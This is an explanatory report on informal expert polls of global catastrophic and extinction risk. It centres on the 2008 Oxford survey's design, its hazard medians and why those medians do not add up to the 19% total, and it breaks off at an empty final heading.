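# Informal polls of catastrophic-risk researchers: what they asked, what they found and what the numbers can bear

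## What these polls measure and why researchers are asked

Since 2008, people who study threats to humanity have occasionally filled in questionnaires about how likely those threats are. A typical question asks for the percentage chance that humanity will die out before 2100, either from any cause or from a named one such as nuclear war. Most of these polls are informal. The organisers question whoever attends or accepts an invitation, without drawing a representative sample or training anyone to answer. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008) reports the best-known poll, taken at an Oxford conference in July 2008. A recent one, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, dates from February 2026. Both polls ask about the period up to 2100, but they ask about different outcomes.

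### Four outcomes

A global catastrophe is an event that does serious harm to human well-being on a global scale, whether or not anyone survives it, but there is no fixed threshold for how much harm counts. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford institute that hosted the 2008 conference, pointed out that such events are common in history even if one counts only disasters with more than 10 million deaths, such as the Black Death and the two World Wars. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), ÓhÉigeartaigh's review of the field, mentions a stricter threshold from the Global Challenges Foundation, the loss of 10% of the world's population. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed somewhere between 17 million and 100 million people, or 1 to 5% of those then alive, so it meets the first threshold but not the second.

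Human extinction means the death of every human being, which is much harder to bring about. A disaster would have to reach people in every environment they inhabit, or leave the last groups unable to feed themselves or have children. Some climate modellers think a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill over 5 billion people, mostly through famine. That would leave billions alive, and ÓhÉigeartaigh considers nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly.

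An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. A world dictatorship that never ends would not be extinction, but most writers on the subject would call it an existential catastrophe. "Potential" is difficult to pin down, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, warn that it is harder than it first seems to say what should count. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports critics' complaint that most people alive today would probably not share, as an ideal, the future that the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers desirable, though his definition is in common use. Two respondents could therefore expect the same future and still give different probabilities of existential catastrophe. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post for people working on these problems, sensibly recommends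 that anyone who means extinction write "extinction".

Permanent disempowerment means that people survive but permanently lose control of their future. The 2026 poll asked about it in the same question as extinction without defining it, and respondents' comments show that they interpreted it quite differently. One did not count a future in which considered human preferences still had a major influence, even if present-day humans were no longer around. Another thought that disempowerment could well happen but that the future might still be good.

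| Event | Global catastrophe | Human extinction | Existential catastrophe | Permanent disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1918 influenza | Depends on the threshold | No | No | No |
| A nuclear war kills half of humanity; the survivors rebuild | Yes | No | No | No |
| An engineered virus kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, since nobody survives |
| A world dictatorship never ends | Yes | No | Yes | Depends on whether rule by a few humans counts |
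| AI systems take all major decisions for good and keep people comfortable | Disputed | No | Depends on the meaning of "potential" | Yes |

### Why there is no frequency to look up

Nobody can estimate the chance of human extinction by counting past cases, the way an insurer estimates the chance of a house fire. As Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) note in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, there are no examples of *Homo sapiens* going extinct. Many other species have died out, but humans differ from them too much in range and technology for those extinctions to settle the question.

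The one piece of indirect evidence is that humanity has survived so far. If the risk of extinction is a constant $\mu$ per year, the chance of surviving for $t$ years is $e^{-\mu t}$. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues set $t$ at 200,000 years, a conservative age for the species, and asked which values of $\mu$ are compatible with surviving that long. At a risk of 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance of doing so is about one in a million, so they consider any higher risk almost ruled out. At 1 in 87,000 per year, the chance is one in ten, and they think the true risk is probably lower. Over a century, these two annual risks amount to about 0.7% and 0.1%.

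Survivorship bias is a concern because only a species that has survived can do this calculation, so a long record may carry no information. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this idea by supposing that early humans had to pass some further step, such as acquiring language, before anyone could study the past. In their simplest model, the bounds change by less than a factor of two. If extinction were very likely, most of the few survivors would have passed the step early and would look back on a short history, but ours is long. This reasoning fails if the step always takes a fixed and very long time, which the three researchers find implausible.

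The bigger limitation is that the bound covers only hazards our ancestors also faced, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. It does not apply to nuclear weapons or engineered diseases. Even for natural hazards, the risk analyst Seth Baum has cautioned that modern civilisation may be fragile in ways that earlier humans were not.

For newer hazards, some researchers estimate the risk by splitting the disaster into steps and multiplying their probabilities. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes two teams that did this for influenza research that makes viruses more dangerous. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it escapes and spreads. Although they used the same model for the same risk, their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. This method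 makes the assumptions visible, but someone still has to choose the inputs.

So people fall back on judgement. Beard and colleagues reviewed the published estimates and found that 45% of the sources, including every source on artificial intelligence, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model or data. A probability of this sort is a degree of belief. A respondent who writes "5%" is stating how strongly they expect the event, given what they know, rather than how often civilisations die out. The answer also depends on what the respondent assumes other people will do, because people who take a threat seriously may act against it and so lower the risk. Beard and colleagues assume for their own purposes that efforts at prevention continue at roughly the present level. Respondents to the 2026 question had to make their own assumption.

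Researchers are asked for these rough estimates mainly because funders and governments have to divide money and attention between threats. Choosing between pandemic research and asteroid tracking implies a view on their relative likelihood, even if nobody writes it down. Asking many people can also improve the estimate. If each respondent has some information and makes independent mistakes, the mistakes tend to cancel and the median answer improves as the group grows. That argument depends mostly on independence, which is doubtful among colleagues who read the same books and are answering at the same conference.

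### Informal polls and structured elicitation

Handing out a form is only one way to collect judgements. Structured expert elicitation is the name for a family of more demanding procedures, which engineers, climate scientists and intelligence analysts have used for decades. Versions differ, but a full one would run roughly like this:

1. The organisers choose experts by a stated rule, so that readers can see whom they left out.
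2. They train the experts in probabilistic reasoning. Even one hour of this noticeably improves forecasts, according to research that Beard and colleagues cite.
3. They set test questions with known answers and give more weight to the experts who do well.
4. Each expert makes a first estimate in private and writes down the reasons.
5. A facilitator sends round an anonymous summary, people with extreme answers defend them, and everyone may revise.
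6. The organisers combine the final estimates by a rule they fixed beforehand, and score them once events have settled the question.

The feedback rounds in step 5 are the core of the Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. A newer variant, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), lets experts argue with one another directly without pushing them towards consensus. An informal poll typically collects one estimate per person, often without reasons, and reports the median.

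The extra steps can change experts' answers. Beard and colleagues describe an unpublished study in which David Manheim asked infectious-disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people. At first the experts tended to reject the question, saying no such thing could happen, which a paper form would have recorded as a zero or a blank. Manheim pointed to other natural events with catastrophic effects, asked for a fundamental reason why disease should be different, and had the experts work out what properties such a pathogen would need. By the end there was a reasonable degree of consensus, and only one expert still called the event impossible, now with an argument about public health responses.

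The method is hard to apply to extinction because it relies on scoring forecasts against results. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an event an 80% chance scores $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. Nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of human extinction. Organisers could instead give more weight to people who do well on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether that skill carries over. The best performers in the Good Judgement Project, a large forecasting study, lost much of their accuracy on questions more than twelve months ahead.

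Structured methods have problems too. Participants may adjust their answers to avoid holding up an agreement, or become entrenched in opposing camps once a discussion starts, and repeated rounds don't fix a badly chosen panel. Beard and colleagues still rate training and feedback above simple opinion surveys for rigour and handling uncertainty, but they rate weighting by past performance no higher than a simple survey. The main argument for the informal poll is that a small research group can afford one.

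### Median, mean and interquartile range

Suppose five people give the probability of some catastrophe as 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 80%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by five, or about 21%.

Four of the five people answered below the 21% mean. The person who said 80% contributes 16 of those 21 percentage points, and the person who said 0.1% contributes 0.02. If the highest answer dropped from 80% to 30%, the mean would fall to about 11% and the median would not change. If the lowest answer dropped from 0.1% to one in a million, a thousand times lower, the mean would still round to 21%. Probabilities cannot go below zero, so when most answers are small, a few high ones raise the mean by more than any low answer can reduce it.

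This is a reason to report the median, though it does not make the median correct. The median does not depend on how far away the extremes are, so if the person at 80% knows something the others do not, the median does not reflect that knowledge.

The interquartile range runs from the value a quarter of the way up the ordered list to the value three quarters of the way up. Here it goes from 1% to 20%, by the convention most spreadsheets use. It measures how much respondents disagree with each other, not how uncertain each one is. If five respondents all answered 5%, the interquartile range would be zero even if each was guessing.

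### Total risk and per-hazard estimates

A poll can ask for the total risk, meaning the probability of the outcome from all causes combined, or for per-hazard estimates, one for each named cause. The 2008 questionnaire asked for both, so a reader might try to check the total against the sum of the per-hazard estimates.

The check nearly works for a single consistent person. If someone gives three independent hazards probabilities of 2%, 3% and 5%, the chance of escaping all three is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 90.3%. The combined risk is therefore about 9.7%, slightly less than the simple sum of 10%, because the sum double-counts cases in which two hazards would each have caused a catastrophe.

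Entries in real lists of hazards can overlap. A nuclear war is also a war, so adding both rows counts it twice and makes the sum too high. A list can leave hazards out too, which makes the sum too low. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that even for natural hazards, it would be hard to say with confidence that any list is complete. Some of the worst scenarios also belong to no single row. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of a world recovering from nuclear war that no longer has the resources to deflect an asteroid.

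Polling a group raises another problem, because medians do not add up the way one person's probabilities do. Suppose three respondents consider two hazards that cannot both happen. The first gives 10% to hazard A and nothing to B, the second gives nothing to A and 10% to B, and the third gives nothing to either. The median for each hazard is 0%, so the medians sum to zero. But the respondents' totals are 10%, 10% and 0%, which have a median of 10%, even though each respondent has been consistent. Beard and colleagues note the same effect in multiplying a group's median probability that superintelligent AI arrives by its median probability that such an AI causes extinction. The product can differ substantially from the median the group would give if asked directly about extinction from superintelligence.

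## The 2008 Oxford poll: who was asked and how the questions were put

The Future of Humanity Institute held its conference on global catastrophic risks at Oxford's Saïd Business School from 17 to 20 July 2008. On its website, *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the institute promised leading experts on a range of hazards and invited readers to register. The journalist Ronald Bailey reported in Reason's *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?* that the institute's director, Nick Bostrom, thought it might be the first conference to cover the full range of such risks. Bostrom was also launching a book of essays on the subject, which he had edited with the cosmologist Milan Ćirković. Hughes (2008), who contributed to the book, wrote in *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford* that the meeting was meant to bring some of the book's contributors together.

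The organisers circulated their questionnaire during the conference, but Sandberg and Bostrom do not say on which day. The day matters a little because the only lectures on AI and nanotechnology were on the Sunday, and anyone who filled in the form earlier had not yet heard them.

### The speakers

The Future of Humanity Institute (2008) programme lists 21 lectures and 26 people, including Bostrom, who opened the proceedings, and Ćirković, who closed them. The institute also published the posts and institutions of everyone except Bostrom. The table below roughly groups these 25 people by post and lecture subject, which involves some judgement. The last column shows where the questionnaire had a row for a hazard in their field.

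| Field | Speakers | Subjects | Rows on the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics and astronomy | 6 | Asteroids and comets, exploding stars, particle physics, the far future of the universe | None |
| Economics, law, insurance and policy | 6 | Social collapse, insurance, attitudes to catastrophe, population and resources | None |
| Nuclear weapons and terrorism | 3 | Nuclear war, nuclear terrorism | Nuclear wars; nuclear terrorism |
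| Biology and medicine | 3 | The 1918 influenza, misuse of biotechnology, biodiversity | Natural pandemic; engineered pandemic |
| Risk and probability, all from the host institute | 3 | Calculations that may themselves be wrong | None |
| Nanotechnology | 2 | Building products atom by atom | Nanotech weapons; nanotech accident |
| Artificial intelligence | 1 | AI as a "wild card" | Superintelligent AI |
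| Climate | 1 | Whether climate change threatens human existence | None |

The physicists and astronomers were the largest group with a technical speciality, but the form listed none of the hazards they had come to talk about, so any probabilities they gave were for risks outside their own field. The only AI specialist was Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

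In a later online discussion of the poll, a commenter pointed out that most attendees were experts on asteroids, nuclear weapons, bioweapons, astrophysics and other subjects rather than AI. That is clearly right for the speakers, but the commenter cited no attendance list to support it for the audience. Even so, the idea of dangerous AI was not new to everyone in the room. Five of the 25 listed speakers held positions at the Future of Humanity Institute, which already counted AI among the technologies it studied.

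### How many people answered

Sandberg and Bostrom's text does not give the number of respondents, their fields or a response rate. Beard and colleagues complain that many surveys of this kind show little concern for the diversity of participants or for statistical rigour, and the missing details make it hard to defend the 2008 poll against either criticism.

An appendix plots the individual answers as grey dots, shifted slightly so that identical answers do not overlap. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blanks, so counting the dots in a plot would, in principle, give the number of people who answered that item. This number could differ between plots, and the largest would give only a minimum for the number of forms returned. The dots do not show anyone's profession or how many people received the form, which is also needed to calculate a response rate.

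Accounts by people who attended do not give a headcount. Reason's correspondent, whose travel expenses the institute paid, described a "small, and rather dapper audience" at the opening lecture on the Thursday evening. His presence shows that the audience included at least one journalist. Hughes posted photographs and stories about the pub. Sandberg's blog post, published four days after the conference ended, mentions only "lots of smart people".

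One list of names survives from that week, but it is from a policy workshop on 21 July, which many of the conference participants stayed to attend. Tickell (2008), *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks*, lists 28 participants. Seventeen of them were on the conference programme. The other eleven include civil servants and Oxford academics who may never have seen the questionnaire.

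The 26 names on the conference programme are therefore the closest we have to a minimum attendance figure, assuming everyone turned up. If only 30 people attended, the poll would have been largely a poll of the lecturers, but if 150 did, most of the answers could have come from people about whom we know only that they chose to spend a weekend on the subject.

### What the form asked

Participants had to give their "best guess" at the chance of various disasters before 2100. For each of eight hazards, they gave the probability that it would kill at least 1 million people, that it would kill at least 1 billion, and that it would cause human extinction. They also estimated the overall risk of extinction, for a total of 25 probabilities. The form then had space for other hazards and for advice to policymakers.

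A "best guess" is a single number, and Sandberg and Bostrom report no ranges, confidence ratings or reasons. A virologist's considered estimate for a pandemic would therefore have looked the same as an astronomer's hunch about one. Sandberg remarked in a blog post, *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008), that merely asking people to estimate likelihoods invites them to mix up probability with concern. The poll did not use prediction markets, the Delphi method or peer review. Participants in the workshop on 21 July, many of whom had just attended the conference, listed these among the better tools they advised governments to use for assessing catastrophic risks.

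The three severities are nested. Extinction would kill more than a billion people, and a billion deaths are also more than a million, so a consistent respondent's numbers cannot rise from left to right. The steps between the severities are very uneven. The Future of Humanity Institute had said that a disaster with 10,000 deaths was too small to be a global catastrophe and one with 10 million was large enough, but it had declined to draw a line between them, and the 1 million column falls in that range. The form's 1 billion column does not distinguish the death of about one person in seven then alive from the death of all but a few thousand.

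The form also asked about extinction for every hazard, even where that outcome seemed far-fetched. It included extinction from nuclear terrorism, for example, although William Potter, who lectured on the subject, told the policy workshop two days later that he found it implausible in the near term for non-state actors to threaten humanity's extinction by nuclear means.

The labels for the eight hazards do not all count the same thing:

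- Four ask for the total killed: in all wars (including civil wars), in all nuclear wars, in all acts of nuclear terrorism, and by superintelligent AI.
- Three ask for the number killed in the single biggest event of its kind: a natural pandemic, an engineered pandemic, and a nanotech accident.
- One asks for the number killed by molecular nanotech weapons, without specifying whether to add separate attacks together.

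If ten wars and ten natural pandemics occurred before 2100 and each event killed 200,000 people, the wars and the pandemics would each kill 2 million in total. The wars would pass the lowest threshold because their deaths are added together, but the pandemics would not, because only the biggest one counts. Reading the first column as a ranking of dangers therefore favours war over disease. The problem shrinks towards the right of the table, because an event that wipes out humanity would probably be the biggest of its kind and account for most of the total deaths.

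The categories also overlap. "All wars" includes nuclear wars, so nobody could consistently give nuclear war the higher probability. Respondents had to decide for themselves whether "all wars" also included an army's release of an engineered virus or a war fought with nanotech weapons. They do not seem to have all decided alike. The median probability of extinction was 5% for nanotech weapons and 4% for all wars, but anyone who thought of nanotech weapons purely as weapons of war should have given all wars at least as high a probability. Some respondents may have been thinking of terrorists using nanotech weapons.

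For AI and nanotechnology, each answer combines a judgement about whether the technology will exist before 2100 with a judgement about whether it will then kill people. The form did not ask for the first judgement separately. A respondent who answered 5% for AI could have thought that superintelligence was certain to arrive and fairly safe, or that it was unlikely to arrive and very dangerous, and the difference matters to policymakers.

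### Missing hazards and what respondents added

The form had no row for climate change or for asteroids and comets, although both topics had lectures. Sandberg and Bostrom write that they did not intend the list to include all the biggest risks, but they do not explain how they chose the eight they listed.

The conference material suggests some possible reasons. Michael Brooks wrote in New Scientist that the meeting was meant to leave slow-burn disasters aside (article reposted to a newsgroup by Sir Frederick, 2008, in *Bad News*). After the conference, Sandberg described climate change as a slow problem and far "milder" than most of the disasters discussed, though he did not rule out a radical change in climate. In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008), the climate researcher Dave Frame wrote that speculation about climate change as a threat to human existence lay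 well outside established science, and promised to review the evidence. David Morrison of NASA reported that astronomers had already catalogued more than 80% of the most dangerous near-Earth asteroids. The astronomer William Napier thought that an impact was unlikely to cause prompt extinction on historical timescales, but he warned that this assumed the observations were complete.

A missing row doesn't mean that respondents thought the risk was zero. The question about overall risk covered extinction from any cause, so a respondent who worried about comets could have included them in that answer, and no other row in the table would show it.

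Several respondents used the free-text space to add a totalitarian world government, disasters brought on by climate change, or ecological and resource crises. Several also wrote in "other risks", including unknowable ones. Sandberg's own list of the top concerns at the conference likewise included "other bangs", his term for extinction events that nobody has thought of yet, alongside bioweapons, nanoweapons and superintelligence. His argument for taking these unknown events seriously starts from the absence of any sign of alien civilisations. If disasters explain that absence, he reasoned, they must be very large and hard to predict, even for a civilisation that suspects them.

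The remaining suggestions were more varied:

- asteroid and comet impacts;
- risks from physics research;
- contamination brought back by space probes;
- electromagnetic pulses;
- high-tech attacks on societies that depend on fragile computer systems;
- genocide and other mass killing by governments;
- bad crisis management;
- declining standards of quality assurance.

Sandberg and Bostrom give no probabilities for any of these and do not record how many people made each suggestion beyond the word "several". An extra row for world dictatorship would not have fully captured that risk, because every column counts deaths. A regime that lasted forever and killed nobody would score zero in all three.

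The advice to policymakers was strongest on nuclear weapons and biotechnology. Several respondents wanted nuclear disarmament, or at least arsenals too small to cause an existential catastrophe. They also wanted smaller stocks of highly enriched uranium and weapons that are harder to launch by accident. Respondents showed much interest in defences against the misuse of biotechnology, and one option was a global body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They split over nanotechnology, AI and the enhancement of human cognition. Some would have avoided funding these technologies, while others proposed crash programmes to make sure the right people developed them first. Other ideas included refuges, more resilient societies and preparation for whole categories of disaster instead of individual types.

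Much of this resembles the lectures. In their abstracts, Joseph Cirincione describes thousands of nuclear weapons ready for launch within 15 minutes, and Robin Hanson proposes special sanctuaries from which a few survivors could rebuild society. Respondents may have been repeating what they had just heard, or the lecturers may have filled in the forms themselves. It is impossible to tell without a list of respondents.

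### Did the deadline apply to every hazard?

There has been some doubt about whether the questions on individual hazards had a deadline. The appendix to Beard and colleagues' review says of these predictions that "no time frame was given". Michael Aird (2020), who compiled a database of published estimates of existential risk, noted this remark beside seven of the 2008 entries. Each time, he added that he thought it was incorrect, based on the phrasing of the original report, but that he was not certain.

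An estimate of 5% "before 2100" is a very different claim from an estimate of 5% "ever", and only the first can sensibly be compared with a total that runs to 2100. After the conference, Sandberg gave the example of a giant meteor, which is extremely unlikely to strike in any given year but almost sure to do so eventually if nobody stops it.

The doubt is understandable, because the date appears only in the bottom row of the results table, "Overall risk of extinction prior to 2100". The eight rows above it have no date, and neither do the labels in the appendix. Beard and colleagues also split the survey into five numbered entries in their literature review, and a row copied on its own omits whatever the introduction said about it.

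That introduction supports Aird. According to its first paragraph, participants had to estimate "the chance that there will be disasters of different types before 2100". "Disasters of different types" can only refer to the individual hazards, since the total is not a type of disaster. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks* page on its reports describes the survey in nearly the same words. This is weak additional support, because the institute may have paraphrased the introduction to its own study.

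The answers also suggest that the deadline applied to every question. The median probability that a natural pandemic would kill at least a million people was 60%. That is a reasonable guess for a period of about 92 years, but it would be strangely low with no deadline, since such a pandemic had already happened in 1918. The report does not reproduce the form's layout. The deadline may have appeared only once, at the top, where a hurried respondent could have missed it, but the question writers evidently meant it to cover all the questions.

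Because the overall estimate had a known deadline, Aird could convert it in his database from 19% over 92 years to 20.47% per century to compare it with others. The result is falsely precise, since the conversion assumes that the risk is the same every year. Sandberg's post, by contrast, says that pandemics and nuclear war make up much of the danger at first, but that engineered weapons might overtake them within a few decades.

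## The 2008 answers, hazard by hazard, and whether they add up to 19%

Sandberg and Bostrom give the median answer to each of the 25 questions. The table keeps their order, from the highest extinction risk to the lowest.

| Hazard | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
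| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Single biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Single biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Extinction from any cause before 2100 | Not asked | Not asked | 19% |

Respondents were almost certain that wars would kill at least a million people, which is unsurprising for a total covering every war over 92 years. The 30% for a billion deaths is more striking, because the Second World War killed well under 100 million. The median for a billion deaths from nuclear wars was only 10%, so nuclear weapons alone don't seem to explain the 30%. Respondents may also have been thinking of newer weapons, since the medians for engineered pandemics and nanotech weapons were 10% too.

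For nuclear war, the median is 10% for a billion deaths and 1% for extinction. In *Yaaay! We're doomed!*, Sandberg wrote that new simulations of nuclear winter had made nuclear war look like a serious near-term risk again, with famine after failed harvests as the main cause of death. He called a terrorist's nuclear bomb "just a local mess", and nuclear terrorism has the lowest extinction median in the table. One bomb could not directly kill a billion people, so anyone who gave nuclear terrorism a 1% chance of doing so was presumably imagining many bombs or a wider war set off by the first.

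Respondents thought a natural pandemic was twice as likely as an engineered one to kill a million people, but only half as likely to kill a billion. Their median estimate for extinction was 40 times higher for an engineered pandemic than for a natural one. COVID-19 has since killed well over a million people, so if the virus had a natural origin, the event to which respondents gave a 60% chance has already happened. One such event is weak evidence about whether 60% was a good estimate.

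Only the extinction figure for natural pandemics can be compared with the long record of human survival. Spread evenly over 92 years, 0.05% is about 1 in 184,000 per year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues thought the extinction risk from all natural causes was probably no more than 1 in 87,000 per year, and the pandemic figure is below that limit.

Respondents worried about nanotechnology mainly as a weapon. Their median estimate for extinction by nanotech weapons is ten times their median for extinction by a nanotech accident. AI has the second-lowest median in the first column and shares the highest in the last, so respondents considered it unlikely to cause a disaster but unusually dangerous if it did.

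### Which disasters would leave survivors

If one person's answers are consistent, dividing their probability of extinction by their probability of at least a billion deaths gives the chance that a hazard kills everyone, given that it kills at least a billion people. Someone who answers 10% for at least a billion deaths and 1% for extinction thinks nine out of ten such disasters would leave survivors. The table below shows the same division for the medians, and its last two columns compare the extinction medians with a simple projection.

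| Hazard | Extinction median ÷ 1 billion median | Projected extinction risk | Actual extinction median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 100% | 4.1% | 5% |
| Nanotech weapons | 50% | 7.8% | 5% |
| Nanotech accident | 50% | 0.64% | 0.5% |
| Engineered pandemic | 20% | 7.4% | 2% |
| All wars | 13% | 22% | 4% |
| Nuclear wars | 10% | 7.4% | 1% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 3% | 0.47% | 0.03% |
| Natural pandemic | 1% | 2.5% | 0.05% |

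Read this way, the answers suggest that a natural pandemic that killed a billion people would almost always leave survivors, and so would most nuclear wars on that scale, but that an AI disaster of the same size would leave none. One plausible reason is that a virus spreads only where people have contact with one another, and famine may spare places that can still grow or catch food, whereas a hostile superintelligence could look for survivors.

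The projection is a way to check how much of this comes from the uneven sizes of the steps. Going from a million deaths to a billion multiplies the toll by 1,000. Going from a billion to everyone alive in 2008, about 6.7 billion people, multiplies it by less than seven. Sandberg points out in his post that many kinds of disaster follow a power law, so that each time the toll grows by a given factor, the probability shrinks by a fixed factor. He thought the death tolls of wars and mass killings by governments could reach the total human population.

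One way to check the extinction medians is to project them from each hazard's first two medians, assuming a power law. For nuclear wars, the probability falls from 30% to 10% as the toll grows a thousandfold. At the same rate, a further 6.7-fold increase in the toll would reduce it only to 7.4%, but the actual extinction median was 1%. The extinction medians for wars, pandemics and nuclear terrorism are all far below their projections, so respondents seem to have thought that killing the last few survivors would be much harder than killing the first few billion people. The shortfall is smaller for nanotechnology, and the AI median is slightly above its projection.

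All of this uses ratios of medians, which are only a rough guide to what any respondent believed. Imagine three people who answer the AI questions as follows:

- The first gives 1% for a billion deaths and 0.01% for extinction.
- The second gives 5% for both.
- The third gives 40% for a billion deaths and 8% for extinction.

Both medians are 5%, so their ratio is 100%. But the three people's conditional probabilities are 1%, 100% and 20%, with a median of 20%. Two of the three expect survivors, although the ratio of the medians suggests there would be none. If an odd number of consistent people answer both questions, equal medians guarantee only that at least one person gave the same probability to both.

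Rounding adds to the problem, because people who answer in steps such as 1%, 5% and 10% cannot express small differences. The difference between 10% for nuclear wars and 13% for all wars is therefore not worth interpreting. The difference between 1% for natural pandemics and 100% for AI is so large that respondents probably did expect different levels of risk.

### Adding up the hazards

The survey asked for the 19% total in a separate question, so we can compare it with the eight rows. *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, a forum post that collects estimates of extinction risk, could suggest that the total comes from combining the rows, because it says of the survey's risks, "Taken together, they give a 19% chance by 2100."

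The eight extinction medians sum to 17.58%. Combined as independent risks, they give slightly less:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{8}(1-p_i) = 1-(0.95)^2(0.96)(0.98)(0.99)(0.995)(0.9995)(0.9997) \approx 16.4\%$$

Since the all-wars row already includes nuclear wars, it makes sense to repeat both calculations without the nuclear row.

| Rows included | Simple sum | Combined as independent risks |
|---|---|---|
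| All eight hazards | 17.58% | 16.4% |
| Seven hazards, without nuclear wars | 16.6% | 15.6% |

Which column is right depends on how respondents read the question. The form asked how many people each hazard would kill. If respondents took that literally, the simple sum is right, apart from the overlaps between rows, because each person can die only once and two separate hazards cannot each kill everyone. If they instead judged whether each hazard would be enough to kill everyone, the column that combines the answers as independent risks is right, but only if one disaster makes another neither more nor less likely. That condition fails if, for example, a war leads somebody to release an engineered virus.

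All four results are close to 19%, differing from it by 1.4 to 3.4 percentage points. The difference might reflect the risk that respondents gave to hazards missing from the form, such as asteroids, climate collapse or disasters nobody has thought of.

This reading works only if some respondent gave the median answer to every question, and the poll may not have included such a person. That person's listed hazards could add up to at most 16.6%, because nuclear wars are already included in all wars. At least 2.4 points of the 19% would have to come from something else, and more if other listed hazards overlapped.

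### Why the medians do not add

The example of three respondents and two hazards in the report's first section used zeros, but the same problem arises when everyone takes both hazards seriously. Suppose that hazards A and B cannot both cause extinction and that nothing else can cause it.

| Respondent | Hazard A | Hazard B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 10% | 11% |
| Second | 10% | 1% | 11% |
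| Third | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 11% |
| Mean | 4% | 4% | 8% |

The hazard medians sum to 2%, but the median total is 11%. The gap arises because two respondents each gave a high estimate for a different hazard, and neither estimate affects the median for its hazard. All three respondents gave unlisted hazards no risk, so it would be wrong to attribute the 9-point difference to those hazards.

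The error can also go the other way. If the third respondent answers 10% for both hazards instead, the hazard medians rise to 10% each and sum to 20%, while the median total stays at 11%. Now suppose all three respondents also give a 9% chance to a hazard missing from the form. Their totals become 20%, 20% and 29%, with a median of 20%. The medians for the listed hazards also sum to 20%, so there is no gap even though everyone gave 9% to an unlisted hazard.

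Medians add in the special case where respondents rank in the same order on every question. The person in the middle on AI is then also in the middle on wars and pandemics, and that person's total is the median total. This happens when people differ mainly in how pessimistic they are overall. The order changes between questions when people differ in which danger they fear most, which seems quite likely at a conference where nuclear experts, biologists and an AI researcher each lectured on their own subject. The gap between 17.58% and 19% could then come entirely from disagreement about which hazards matter.

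Dividing one hazard's median by the total has the same weakness. The 5% for AI is about 26% of 19%, but the typical respondent may not have attributed a quarter of the extinction risk to AI. In the table above, each hazard's median is about 9% of the median total, yet two of the three respondents attributed about 91% of their own total to a single hazard.

Unlike the medians, the two means of 4% in the table above sum to the mean total of 8%. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, shows that if each person's probabilities for a complete set of mutually exclusive outcomes sum to 100%, then so do the averages, even when some people's answers are given more weight. The medians in the example are 1% for extinction by A, 1% for extinction by B and 89% for survival, which sum to only 91%.

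Pettigrew also discusses a geometric average, which multiplies the answers together and takes a root. Those averages don't generally sum to 100%, so the method rescales them. In the example, this gives a total risk of about 4.5% when applied to the two hazards and survival, and a little over 6% when applied to the three respondents' totals and survival. The combined risk of extinction therefore depends on whether the question separates the causes, even though the respondents' views are the same.

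Means would not easily fix the 2008 poll's problem, however, because a few high answers can dominate them. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* adds that linear averaging requires respondents to give consistent probabilities and answer every question. In practice, even experts may prefer to judge only the events they feel comfortable with. Because some answers were left blank in the 2008 poll, each row of its table may come from a different set of people.

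A proper test would subtract each respondent's answers for the listed hazards from that person's own total, allowing for overlaps. The remainder would be the risk that person assigned to everything else, and a negative remainder would mean the total was too low for their own list. Sandberg and Bostrom did not publish the answers in a form that allows this.

### The spread of the answers

The dot plots in Appendix A mark each median with a bar but give no quartiles, ranges or means. The dots are unlabelled, so readers can't match a respondent's answers across the AI, war and total plots.

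Measuring the dots' positions would still give an approximate mean for each hazard and for the total. The means would be least reliable for the small risks, where the slight shifts in the dots' positions matter most. If everyone had answered every question consistently, subtracting the sum of the hazard means from the mean total would give a better estimate of the average risk from unlisted hazards, though it would need the same allowance for nuclear wars.

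The medians alone show very little about how much the respondents disagreed. The median could be 19% if everyone had answered between 15% and 25%, but also if half had answered around 2% and most of the others 60%.

Perhaps nobody answered 19%. With an even number of answers, the median is usually the midpoint between the middle two, so 19% could come from answers of 18% and 20%, or of 8% and 30%. In the second case, one more answer could have put the median anywhere from 8% to 30%. The 0.03% for nuclear terrorism could likewise be the midpoint between 0.01% and 0.05%. Sandberg and Bostrom do not say whether any of their medians were midpoints like these.

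### From 19% to a yearly risk

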